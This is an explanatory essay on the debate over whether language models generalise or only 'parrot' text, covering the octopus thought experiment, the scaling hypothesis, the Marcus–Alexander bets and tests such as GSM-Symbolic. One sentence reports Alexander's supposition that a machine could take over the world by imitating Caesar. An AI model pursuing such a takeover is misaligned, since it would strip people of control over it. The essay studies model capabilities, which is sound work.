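# Stochastic parrots or proto-AGI: how views about whether language models generalise shape the response to their failures

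## What are the two views and where did they come from?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers and much of the public disagree about what these models learn from the text they are trained on. On the parrot view, a model recombines patterns from that text without learning general procedures. On the proto-AGI view, it learns general abilities that grow with scale and training, and is therefore an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary.

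The disagreement affects how people interpret a model's mistakes. Someone who holds the parrot view will tend to treat a mistake as a defect in a tool that imitates text, and will want to fix it or restrict the tool's use. The same mistake may look to someone who holds the proto-AGI view like a sign of a growing ability that developers steer badly, and that person will also want safeguards against failures nobody has seen yet.

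### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with a large collection of text, much of it from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

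The penalty for a bad guess, or loss, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, one bit if it gave the correct token an even chance, and eight bits if it spread its guesses evenly over 256 possible characters. To write, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The word "stochastic" refers to this weighted randomness.

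After this stage, a model only continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the best-known method, which the linguist Emily Bender describes in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), data workers or users evaluate the model's outputs, and developers use those evaluations to adjust the parameters further. Developers also use rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The founding arguments on both sides date from 2020 and 2021 and concern only the prediction stage.

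### A table of sums and a rule for addition

Suppose a program must add two whole numbers below 100. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 such sums, and a program can get every one right by storing them in a table. If the entry for 47 + 85 is missing, the program can only fall back on a similar entry, perhaps the one for 47 + 84, which is off by one. A program that uses the schoolbook rule (add the units, carry, add the tens) gets the missing sum right. It also works for thirty-digit numbers, where a table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries.

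The table program is pattern-matching, meaning that it answers from surface resemblance to its examples instead of from a procedure that fits all cases. The rule program generalises, meaning that it succeeds on cases that differ from the training examples in ways that matter to the task. Many procedures fall between the two. For example, a program might add each column correctly but never carry, and still score well on a test with few carries.

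"Generalisation" also has looser uses. Bender separates three: good results on data that developers held back from training, an algorithm that suits many kinds of data, and a program that could learn as flexibly as people do. She regards the last as far more problematic than the others. Held-back data can be a weak test. For example, a program can fill in a missing 47 + 85 in a table of sums by averaging the entries on either side (47 + 84 and 47 + 86 average to 132), and still fail on 470 + 850.

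### The octopus on the cable

The argument behind the parrot view predates the term "stochastic parrot". Around 2019, researchers and journalists were crediting BERT, a language model from Google, with "understanding" language. Bender and Koller (2020) replied in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

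Their argument depends heavily on how they define form and meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. To understand is to recover i from e. An expression also has a conventional meaning, s, which stays the same across contexts. A listener who hears "Open the window!" works out s from knowledge of English, then uses the situation and some guesses about the speaker to infer i. Both s and i connect language to something outside language.

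In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is highly intelligent and very good at statistics, but has never seen the islands or anything on them. O learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats B's reply to similar-looking messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and needs help making a weapon. O can't help because it doesn't know which things the words refer to. When Bender and Koller gave a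 similar message about a bear to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller argue that the training data contain only expressions, never expressions paired with intents, and therefore hold too little information to determine how the two are related. More text does not help, because it also lacks the intents. They make the same point about computer code, saying that a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never on what happens when one runs, lacks the information it would need to execute a program.

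Bender and Koller also set limits to their argument. If developers add photographs or records of interaction, a model might learn meaning to the extent that those data represent what people intend. Bender and Koller also grant that the unit tests in Java code on GitHub, which pair inputs with expected outputs, provide partial grounding for a learner equipped to interpret them. On those terms, it is unclear whether the argument applies to a model after post-training, because a rater who marks a reply as helpful supplies a little evidence of what the user wanted, and a reward for working code supplies evidence of what the code does. In 2026, however, Bender still writes that the models behind current chatbots, at a fundamental level, only manipulate linguistic form.

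### The passage that introduced the parrot

The term "stochastic parrot" came a year after the octopus thought experiment, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper is mainly about the problems with ever larger models, including energy use, bias in web text and training sets too big for anyone to document. It recommends careful curation of data over size. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, signed under a pseudonym. She and Timnit Gebru led Google's AI ethics team, and both lost their jobs in the dispute that followed.

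The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in a passage on why readers find machine text coherent. People make sense of language by automatically modelling the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it, even when no person did. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference ...".

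That description contains two claims. The first is that a model works without reference to meaning. This is the conclusion of the octopus argument, and it depends on what one takes meaning to be. The second is that a model stitches together sequences it has observed. This is a claim about mechanism, and it could be false even if the first is true. For example, a program that has learned to carry digits makes no reference to communicative intent, but "stitching" is a poor word for what it does.

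### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, two months before the octopus paper appeared at a conference. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) argued that its size mattered less than a new behaviour. Developers had usually given a language model further training for each task, but GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. If a user typed some scrambled words with their solutions, then one more scrambled word, the model would often unscramble it. It handled arithmetic, translation and the word analogies of American college entrance tests in the same way, though nobody had trained it for any of them. Branwen calls this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

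Branwen had expected the returns from size to shrink by about this point. They had not. The loss kept falling along a curve that OpenAI researchers had fitted to smaller models, roughly

loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day. GPT-3 used about 3,640 such units, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more computing would give 1.24. The strong form of the scaling hypothesis goes well beyond this curve. It holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they need only train larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data.

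Branwen explains why better prediction might bring something like intelligence by following a model through training, with rough figures for its loss per character. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers it to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3, and near 2 the sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7. The remaining gap comes from things the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead. These mistakes are rare, and fixing one barely lowers the average loss. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Yet Branwen argues that removing the last fractions of a bit requires most of what people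 mean by thinking.

In the same essay, Branwen gives a reason why a large model should learn a rule instead of a lookup table. He pictures a big network as a crowd of smaller sub-models. Those that memorise are the quickest to learn, and a small network with little data will stop there. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that an addition procedure takes up, so memorising the 10,000-entry table above can even take less space than learning to add. But the internet contains far more arithmetic than that, written out or implied. A sub-model that memorised all of it would be huge, and training penalises size. Eventually, perhaps quite suddenly, the simplest sub-model that predicts the data "just is arithmetic".

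This is a reason to expect rules, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 contained any. When a kind of problem is rare in the training text, a model has little pressure not to memorise, so the same model could learn a rule for one task and memorise answers for another. Branwen had long found the argument "too much like a magic trick", because the necessary text might not exist or a model might keep absorbing surface facts indefinitely, but GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. Branwen still wrote "I don't know" about which abilities the next fall in loss would bring.

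Both arguments share the premise that a model cannot memorise everything. Bender and Koller observe that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply, and they conclude that O's replies will eventually go wrong. Branwen concludes instead that training will push the model to learn something better than a lookup table. Which of them is right about a given task depends on what a learner can work out from the training text, and neither argument settles that from first principles.

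### What the phrase has come to mean

In December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". A year later the American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI-related word of the year. Bender has since tried to restore its original sense. In an October 2024 interview, printed in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she says the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird. "Stochastic" means that the repetition is not verbatim, so a model can produce new sentences and still fit the description. She says the phrase is "just a description" of a language model, which people invested in AI took as an insult and turned into a caricature of the argument. She adds that when the output is true or useful, that is "by chance".

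The title of *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (Mitchell, 2026) looks like a retraction, but the quotation marks around "AI" matter because "stochastic parrot" was coined for language models, not for everything sold as AI. Mitchell criticises the inference that language models are intelligent because they are fluent, which people draw because they associate fluent language with intelligence. She calls this "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name".

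The popular claim is bolder than the 2021 paper's. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio quotes a late-2025 essay by Dan Kagan-Kans, who complains that the parrot idea has become "the baseline across much of the left-intellectual landscape" and that people who hold it regard questions about AI's abilities as settled. Salvaggio answers that the 2021 description "was not an indictment of what the system could do". A forum post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, finds several separate arguments in the 2021 paper: that language models lack the right kind of internal process, that their training method cannot produce genuine understanding, and that language needs social grounding. Evidence against one of these may not count against the others. For example, finding an addition procedure inside a model would count against the argument about internal process but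 not the one about social grounding.

If "stochastic parrot" only describes a system that learned from form, no test score can refute it. The popular claim, which is the version people act on, can be tested because it implies that a model should fail when a problem keeps its structure but loses its familiar surface. Testing it is also fair to the linguists, who made predictions of their own. Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They pointed to an experiment in which BERT scored well on a test of argument comprehension, then fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that certain words no longer predicted the answers. In 2026 Bender still offered as "an alternative hypothesis" that testers mistake word prediction for reasoning, and she asked for severe testing before anyone relies on such systems.

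### Three questions inside one slogan

People who say "it's just a parrot" are usually answering three questions at once: whether the model generalises, whether it understands, and whether it is dangerous. Each question needs its own evidence. Researchers can study generalisation by giving the model new problems and inspecting its internals. Whether it understands depends heavily on the definition, and under Bender and Koller's definition a model could solve unfamiliar problems without understanding. How dangerous it is depends on what it can do, what people use it for, and what they connect it to.

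The 2021 paper doesn't fit the expected pairing. Bender and colleagues deny that language models understand, but they list harms that don't require a capable machine. Models repeat slurs and stereotypes from their training text. Extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment boards with fake members who appear to share their views. Attackers can extract personal information from a model's training data, and larger models are more vulnerable. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

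| Case | Does it generalise? | Does it understand? | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toy with a table of stored sums | No | No | No |
| A pocket calculator | Yes, within arithmetic | No | No |
| The translation system behind the arrest | To some extent | No | Yes, when police trust it |
| A model that writes working attacks on unfamiliar software | Yes | No, by Bender and Koller's definition | Yes |
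| A model that predicts text as well as a person can | Yes | Yes, by Branwen's standard | Depends on its aims and its users |

Someone can fully accept the octopus argument and still worry about a model that breaks into computers, because breaking in requires working code but no communicative intent. Believing that models learn real procedures is also compatible with doubting that those procedures serve the ends their developers intended, since that belief alone gives no evidence either way.

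## What can a failure show about what a model has learned?

People who doubt that language models generalise have mostly argued from the models' mistakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, have published long lists of them. In June 2022, after newer models had stopped making many of these mistakes, Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued publicly about what such mistakes mean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined an email discussion of the question, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Marcus and Davis were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

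### The lists of errors

In January 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2 some sentences to finish. In one, a trophy was added to two others, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that even huge amounts of data and computing had produced only superficial, unreliable knowledge, and that researchers should consider investing in other approaches.

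GPT-3 came out a few months later. OpenAI didn't give Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague ran their 157 tests for them. In one test, a thirsty person with a bad cold drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be hard. They had also tried each one on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those the game answered sensibly, without recording how many. But GPT-3 itself gave good answers in 45% of the remaining tests, which shows that a question the model failed in one setting could succeed in another.

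### The exchange of June 2022

Alexander describes a cycle in *My Bet* (2022). A company releases an impressive model. A critic, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks that it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. To illustrate, Alexander gave Marcus's old prompts to the latest version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks. He gave it 4.5 out of six on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it hadn't.

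Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the questions. GPT-3 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", where Marcus wanted "English". But Americans who mention that they are fluent in a language usually mean a second one. When Alexander reworded the prompt to ask about a first language, GPT-3 wrote "English".

He concluded only that the next model would probably fix the current model's errors, and he granted that Marcus might still be right about intelligence. A programmer could stop ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, from greeting a user again in the middle of a conversation, and ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence. But he argued that Marcus's examples gave no evidence of a permanent limit, because later models kept fixing them.

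Marcus agreed that models were now more likely to get any given example right. But he replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that the new failures had the same cause as the old ones, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He meant that the systems had no internal account of objects, people and causes to reason with, only longer word sequences to match. He offered to bet Alexander that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

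Davis pointed out a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only questions that the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not backsliding. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If a tester collects six failures and asks those questions again, the model will get about three right on average, and four or more right about a third of the time, even though it hasn't changed.

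Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran the whole set, minus duplicates, on the newer model. It gave far fewer bizarre answers, but the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, and some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 answered seven, correctly, in 2020 but five in 2022. The new run had only 80 questions, so allowing for chance alone, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about nine percentage points to a gain of about eighteen. The rerun undermines Alexander's scores, but it doesn't show that the model failed to improve.

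Alexander turned down the GPT-4 bet because he too expected Marcus to find failures. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he asked why failures should imply a limit on what later models could do. He argued that if GPT-2 solved 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 solved 40%, a later model might solve all of them. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child lacked a world model. He suspected that people build world models gradually out of pattern-matching, though he was "close to 50-50". He added that a machine could take over the world by imitating Caesar without any true intelligence.

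Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022) that he had never claimed proof. He called the failures "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should seriously consider alternatives. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He also answered each of the five forecasts at the end of Alexander's post.

| Alexander's forecast | His probability | Marcus's answer |
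|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Agrees |
| Before 2030, a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague about what counts as a deep-learning model |
| The first widely accepted AGI descends in some important way from the methods behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is loose enough to cover a half-symbolic system |
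| As above, with no deliberately added neurosymbolic parts | 66% | Takes the bet, and puts the need for symbols at 80% |
| As above, with no paradigm shift of any kind | 40% | Takes the bet, and puts the need for a shift at 90% |

By this point they disagreed about probabilities, and by less than the tone of the argument suggested. Alexander himself thought a paradigm shift was more likely than not.

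### A bet about pictures

Alexander had already made a different bet, with a commenter called Vitor. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, or combining parts in the way a description specifies. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought this showed that it lacked "an actual internal world model", while Alexander thought a slightly better model would fix the problem.

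They staked $100 on five prompts:

- a stained-glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

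On 1 June 2025 they would take the best available model and generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, would settle disputes.

Three months later Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) that Google's Imagen had correctly drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten raters judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on whether the best llama picture was accurate, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

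In January 2024 Surge's founder tested two newer systems, and *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reported that neither had won. By late that year, Alexander had given Google's Imagen 3 three out of five, while a forum post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave it four. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first try, and Gwern ruled that Alexander had won (Alexander, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, 2025).

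Marcus accepted the result but disputed Alexander's interpretation of it. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), he argued that success on some prompts doesn't amount to mastery of compositionality. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It got details wrong four times in a row. Alexander had also found that the model failed when he combined the fox, raven, key, basketball and a newspaper headline in one picture. He compared this failure to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but admitted he couldn't prove the comparison was right.

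### Presence, absence and the difference between ability and behaviour

In his 2020 notes on GPT-3, Gwern writes that sampling, meaning drawing outputs from a model, "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". He compares it to giving a child an IQ test. An intelligent child may do badly if they are frightened, bored or unfamiliar with the language, but it is hard to get a top score by accident.

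Linguists make a related distinction between competence, what a speaker is able to do, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. The wording of a prompt can affect a language model's performance as much as tiredness affects a person's. In a comment on a 2021 essay about larger models, a user called janus reported how often GPT-3 could sort a list of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten worked examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python. The Python version gave no extra information about how to sort, so someone who tried only the plain description would have badly underestimated the model.

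Long tasks can also hide an ability. If one wrong step ruins a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never finish. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes about 37% of its attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and at 99.9%, about 90%. A total failure may therefore come from a small error rate on each step, which also matters in the later dispute about models that collapse on long puzzles.

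Testers can also improve their methods while the model stays the same. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern pairs his rule with a computer security saying, "attacks only get better". By then, prompts that made models write out their reasoning had produced large gains. But better prompts do not correct every wrong answer. When "Let's think step by step" became popular, Davis added it to a question about when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, and its explanation was that a new cow takes nine months to be born.

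### A position between the two

janus was commenting on *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an essay by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who had run a language-model bot on Tumblr. nostalgebraist thought enthusiasts were too impressed by GPT-3 and doubters were not impressed enough. In nostalgebraist's view, making a model larger mostly makes its existing abilities more reliable and adds no fundamentally new ones.

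nostalgebraist lists five ways to get half of a maths test wrong. A student might know only half the techniques, or know them all but tire towards the end. These are the mistakes that examiners expect, so a score of 50% tells them something about what the student has learned. A student might also fail at random, stumble over "solve for X" but not "find X", or play the part of a weak student and keep up the act. nostalgebraist thinks language models fail in these last three ways all the time. They learn to continue text by writers who make mistakes, so a good prediction is sometimes a wrong answer. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned half the material.

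A good score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has a general procedure, either. Replying to janus, nostalgebraist guessed that GPT-3 had no sorting procedure at all, only compressed memories of many programming tutorials that show short lists before and after sorting. Blending those memories would usually be enough to sort five small numbers. nostalgebraist took the large effect of the prompt's style as the sign of this. janus took the same 28%, 50% and 76% as evidence that the model had learned to sort but couldn't always access the ability. We can't tell from the percentages alone which of them was right. Testing longer lists and unusual items would help, because a real procedure should handle them but a blend of tutorials should not.

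nostalgebraist also proposes a better way to look for absence. A researcher who wants to know whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end. The equivalent for a model is further training on the task, which gives an existing ability a reason to appear. If the model still fails, the case for absence is much stronger, though a commenter noted that training could also miss an ability that is there. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did after such training. Prompts were therefore either hiding much of what GPT-3 could do, or its size had bought surprisingly little.

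The essay's forecast has held up less well than its account of testing. nostalgebraist expected little from larger models' abstract reasoning. But in July 2025 Alexander quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who had compared working with a model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student.

### When a success tells you little

Gwern's rule assumes that nobody passes by accident, but a model can pass because its training data included the test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. The five picture prompts had been public for three years when ChatGPT drew them. Marcus suggested that they could have entered the training data, and that developers can also make extra examples to fix any known problem. Yet he reports that the same model correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top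 of it, which leaked copies of Alexander's prompts would not explain. Davis found broader progress when he repeated his own tests of unusual bodies and objects. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) describes ChatGPT as "very substantially improved" since November 2024, though his earlier prompts were public too.

People can also be wrong to suspect that a developer has patched a failure. In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got four contradictory answers. In March it sensibly said no, twice. GPT-3's silly answers to other questions of his seemed to improve overnight, and Smith concluded that OpenAI's contractors were writing corrections by hand. OpenAI denied this and Smith withdrew the claim, according to *Is Open AI cooking the books on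 GPT-3* (2022), a blog post that had initially repeated it. One reader had asked GPT-3 several times about lighting a campfire with a match or a bat, another of Smith's questions, and got a different answer almost every time. A changed answer may come from a patch, a general update to the model, or chance.

Researchers can check for contamination. *Against LLM Reductionism* (Grunewald, 2023) describes how a Google team did this after its model solved about half of a set of difficult maths problems. The team searched the training data for the 100 problems on which the model did best and did not find them. It then changed the wording and numbers in problems, and the model did no worse. It also compared the model's solutions with the published ones, and the phrasing differed except where answers were very short. Changing the numbers is the most useful of these checks because it makes a memorised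 answer wrong, while a search can miss a paraphrased problem.

### How far one result should move you

Suppose there are only two possibilities. Under S the model has no general procedure for a task, and under G it has one but uses it unreliably. Someone who starts undecided gives each a probability of 50%. Assume that the model fails a typical question 90% of the time under S and 50% of the time under G. These figures are invented, but Bayes' rule then says exactly how much a failure should change that person's mind:

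P(S after one failure) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

One failure moves S from 50% to about 64%. That fits Marcus's phrase "evidence (not proof)". Now the tester rewords the question and the model gets it right, which has a probability of 0.1 under S and 0.5 under G:

P(S after the success as well) = (0.64 × 0.1) / (0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.5) ≈ 0.26.

The success counts for more than the failure because it is five times as likely under G as under S, while the failure was less than twice as likely under S as under G. But if the reworded question was in the training data, the model might be just as likely to succeed under S as under G, in which case the probability of S stays at 64%.

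How the tester selects the evidence also matters. Someone who asks 20 questions and publishes only a failure will almost certainly find one under either hypothesis, so that failure is almost no evidence for either one. Marcus's GPT-4 bet had this weakness. A model that fails only 5% of the time will still fail about ten times in 200 questions. The failure rate would have been informative, and Marcus did allow that there might be "fewer absolute howlers per attempt".

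The picture bet was lenient in the other direction because each prompt had ten chances. A model that drew each image correctly just 10% of the time would succeed on 65% of prompts and win the bet about 77% of the time. ChatGPT did much better than the terms required by getting all five pictures right on the first try. A model with a 10% success rate would do that once in 100,000 attempts, and one with a 50% success rate about once in 32. Contamination would weaken that evidence, but Alexander's win was stronger than the rules of his bet made it look.

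### Excuses that fit any result

A believer in general abilities can answer every failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked. *GPT-3*, a tutorial on writing prompts, comes close to this when it states that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". If this excuse is always allowed, failure is equally likely under S and G, and no number of failures could count as evidence for S. Gwern's practice was stricter. Before concluding that a model could not do something, he checked for four other causes: too little room for the text, a poor prompt, tokens that hide the letters a task depends on, and bad luck in sampling. He also looked at the probabilities behind the answers. On a parity task, where the answer is 0 or 1 depending on whether a count is even or odd, GPT-3 gave each answer a probability of almost exactly 50% however many examples he added, which is good evidence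 that it wasn't learning the task from its prompt.

A doubter can likewise answer every success by saying that the model is still only remixing. Marcus came close to this in 2022 when he described the improvements as "just richer parroting of larger corpora". If that description fits every possible success, no success can count as evidence for G. Critics are still entitled to devise new tests. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples...*, defends Marcus and Davis by arguing that scientists need sharper instruments as they learn more and have no reason to stick to one benchmark. This is a good defence as long as the critic also says beforehand which result would count against their view.

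Marcus once promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh, provided it was just a bigger GPT-3 with "no extra bells and whistles". Developers now routinely add post-training and tools, so a model could do everything on his list without meeting that condition. His bets with Alexander have a similar problem, because it is unclear whether a chatbot that calls a calculator counts as neurosymbolic.

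For a fair test of the frog problem, both sides would need to agree on the terms first. They could write a program that generates new questions with different animals, numbers and wording, and draw 200 of them after the model's training has ended. The believer would have a day to improve the prompt on separate practice questions, after which it would stay fixed. The model would answer each question once. An earlier model would answer the same 200, to show whether the newer one fails any that the earlier one got right. On the figures above, S predicts about 20 correct answers and G about 100. The two sides could agree that fewer than 40 supports S, more than 80 supports G, and anything in between means neither description was good.

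Marcus has one prediction still open, that counterexamples to compositionality will be easy to find at the end of 2027. He does not define "easy", but a definition could come from his own search in July 2025, when he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

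## Do models still succeed when problems are new?

To test whether a model has a general procedure, researchers take problems it gets right, change them in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who knows the method, and measure how far accuracy falls. Changing the names and numbers exposes memorised answers. Adding an irrelevant sentence exposes a habit of calculating with every number in the text. Changing a rule, for example by asking for addition in base 9, exposes a procedure that works only under the usual rule. The changed problems must be about as easy as the originals, though, which is hard to ensure.

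### Tests with new rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 tasks under unusual rules. They describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of rules. They varied w, whereas most tests vary x. For example, they asked about chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and about programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

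In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, so a column that adds up to nine becomes 0 with 1 to carry. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10, but in base 9 both columns carry and the answer is 100. Someone who knows how to carry in base 10 only needs to be told to carry at nine instead of ten.

A model might fail simply because it ignored the instruction about the base. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked an easier question that depended on the same rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from near-perfect to near-zero.

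On most tasks the models still beat chance, so they had learned something that transferred. But they added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. This is hard to explain if the models used a general procedure for carrying, which shouldn't depend on how often a base appears in text. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They also acknowledge that some of their changes may have made a task harder, since base 11, for instance, has an extra digit to keep track of.

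Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a similar test by Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis. Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the parrot paper). People and GPT models can both work out that if abcd becomes abce, then ijkl becomes ijkm. Mitchell and Lewis then rearranged the alphabet. If b and u trade places, b comes right after t, so qrst should become qrsb. People still did well, but the GPT models of early 2024 did worse than with the normal alphabet.

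### Grade-school sums with new numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths questions, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

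Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied from one set of 100 problems to the next. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini model scored about 15 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst.

The largest drops came from adding a clause that makes no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65%, and showing the models eight worked solutions to versions of the same question without the extra clause didn't fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues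 suggest that the models match a problem to solution steps they saw in training. Word problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a pupil might make the same mistake, but probably not right after seeing eight correct solutions to the same question.

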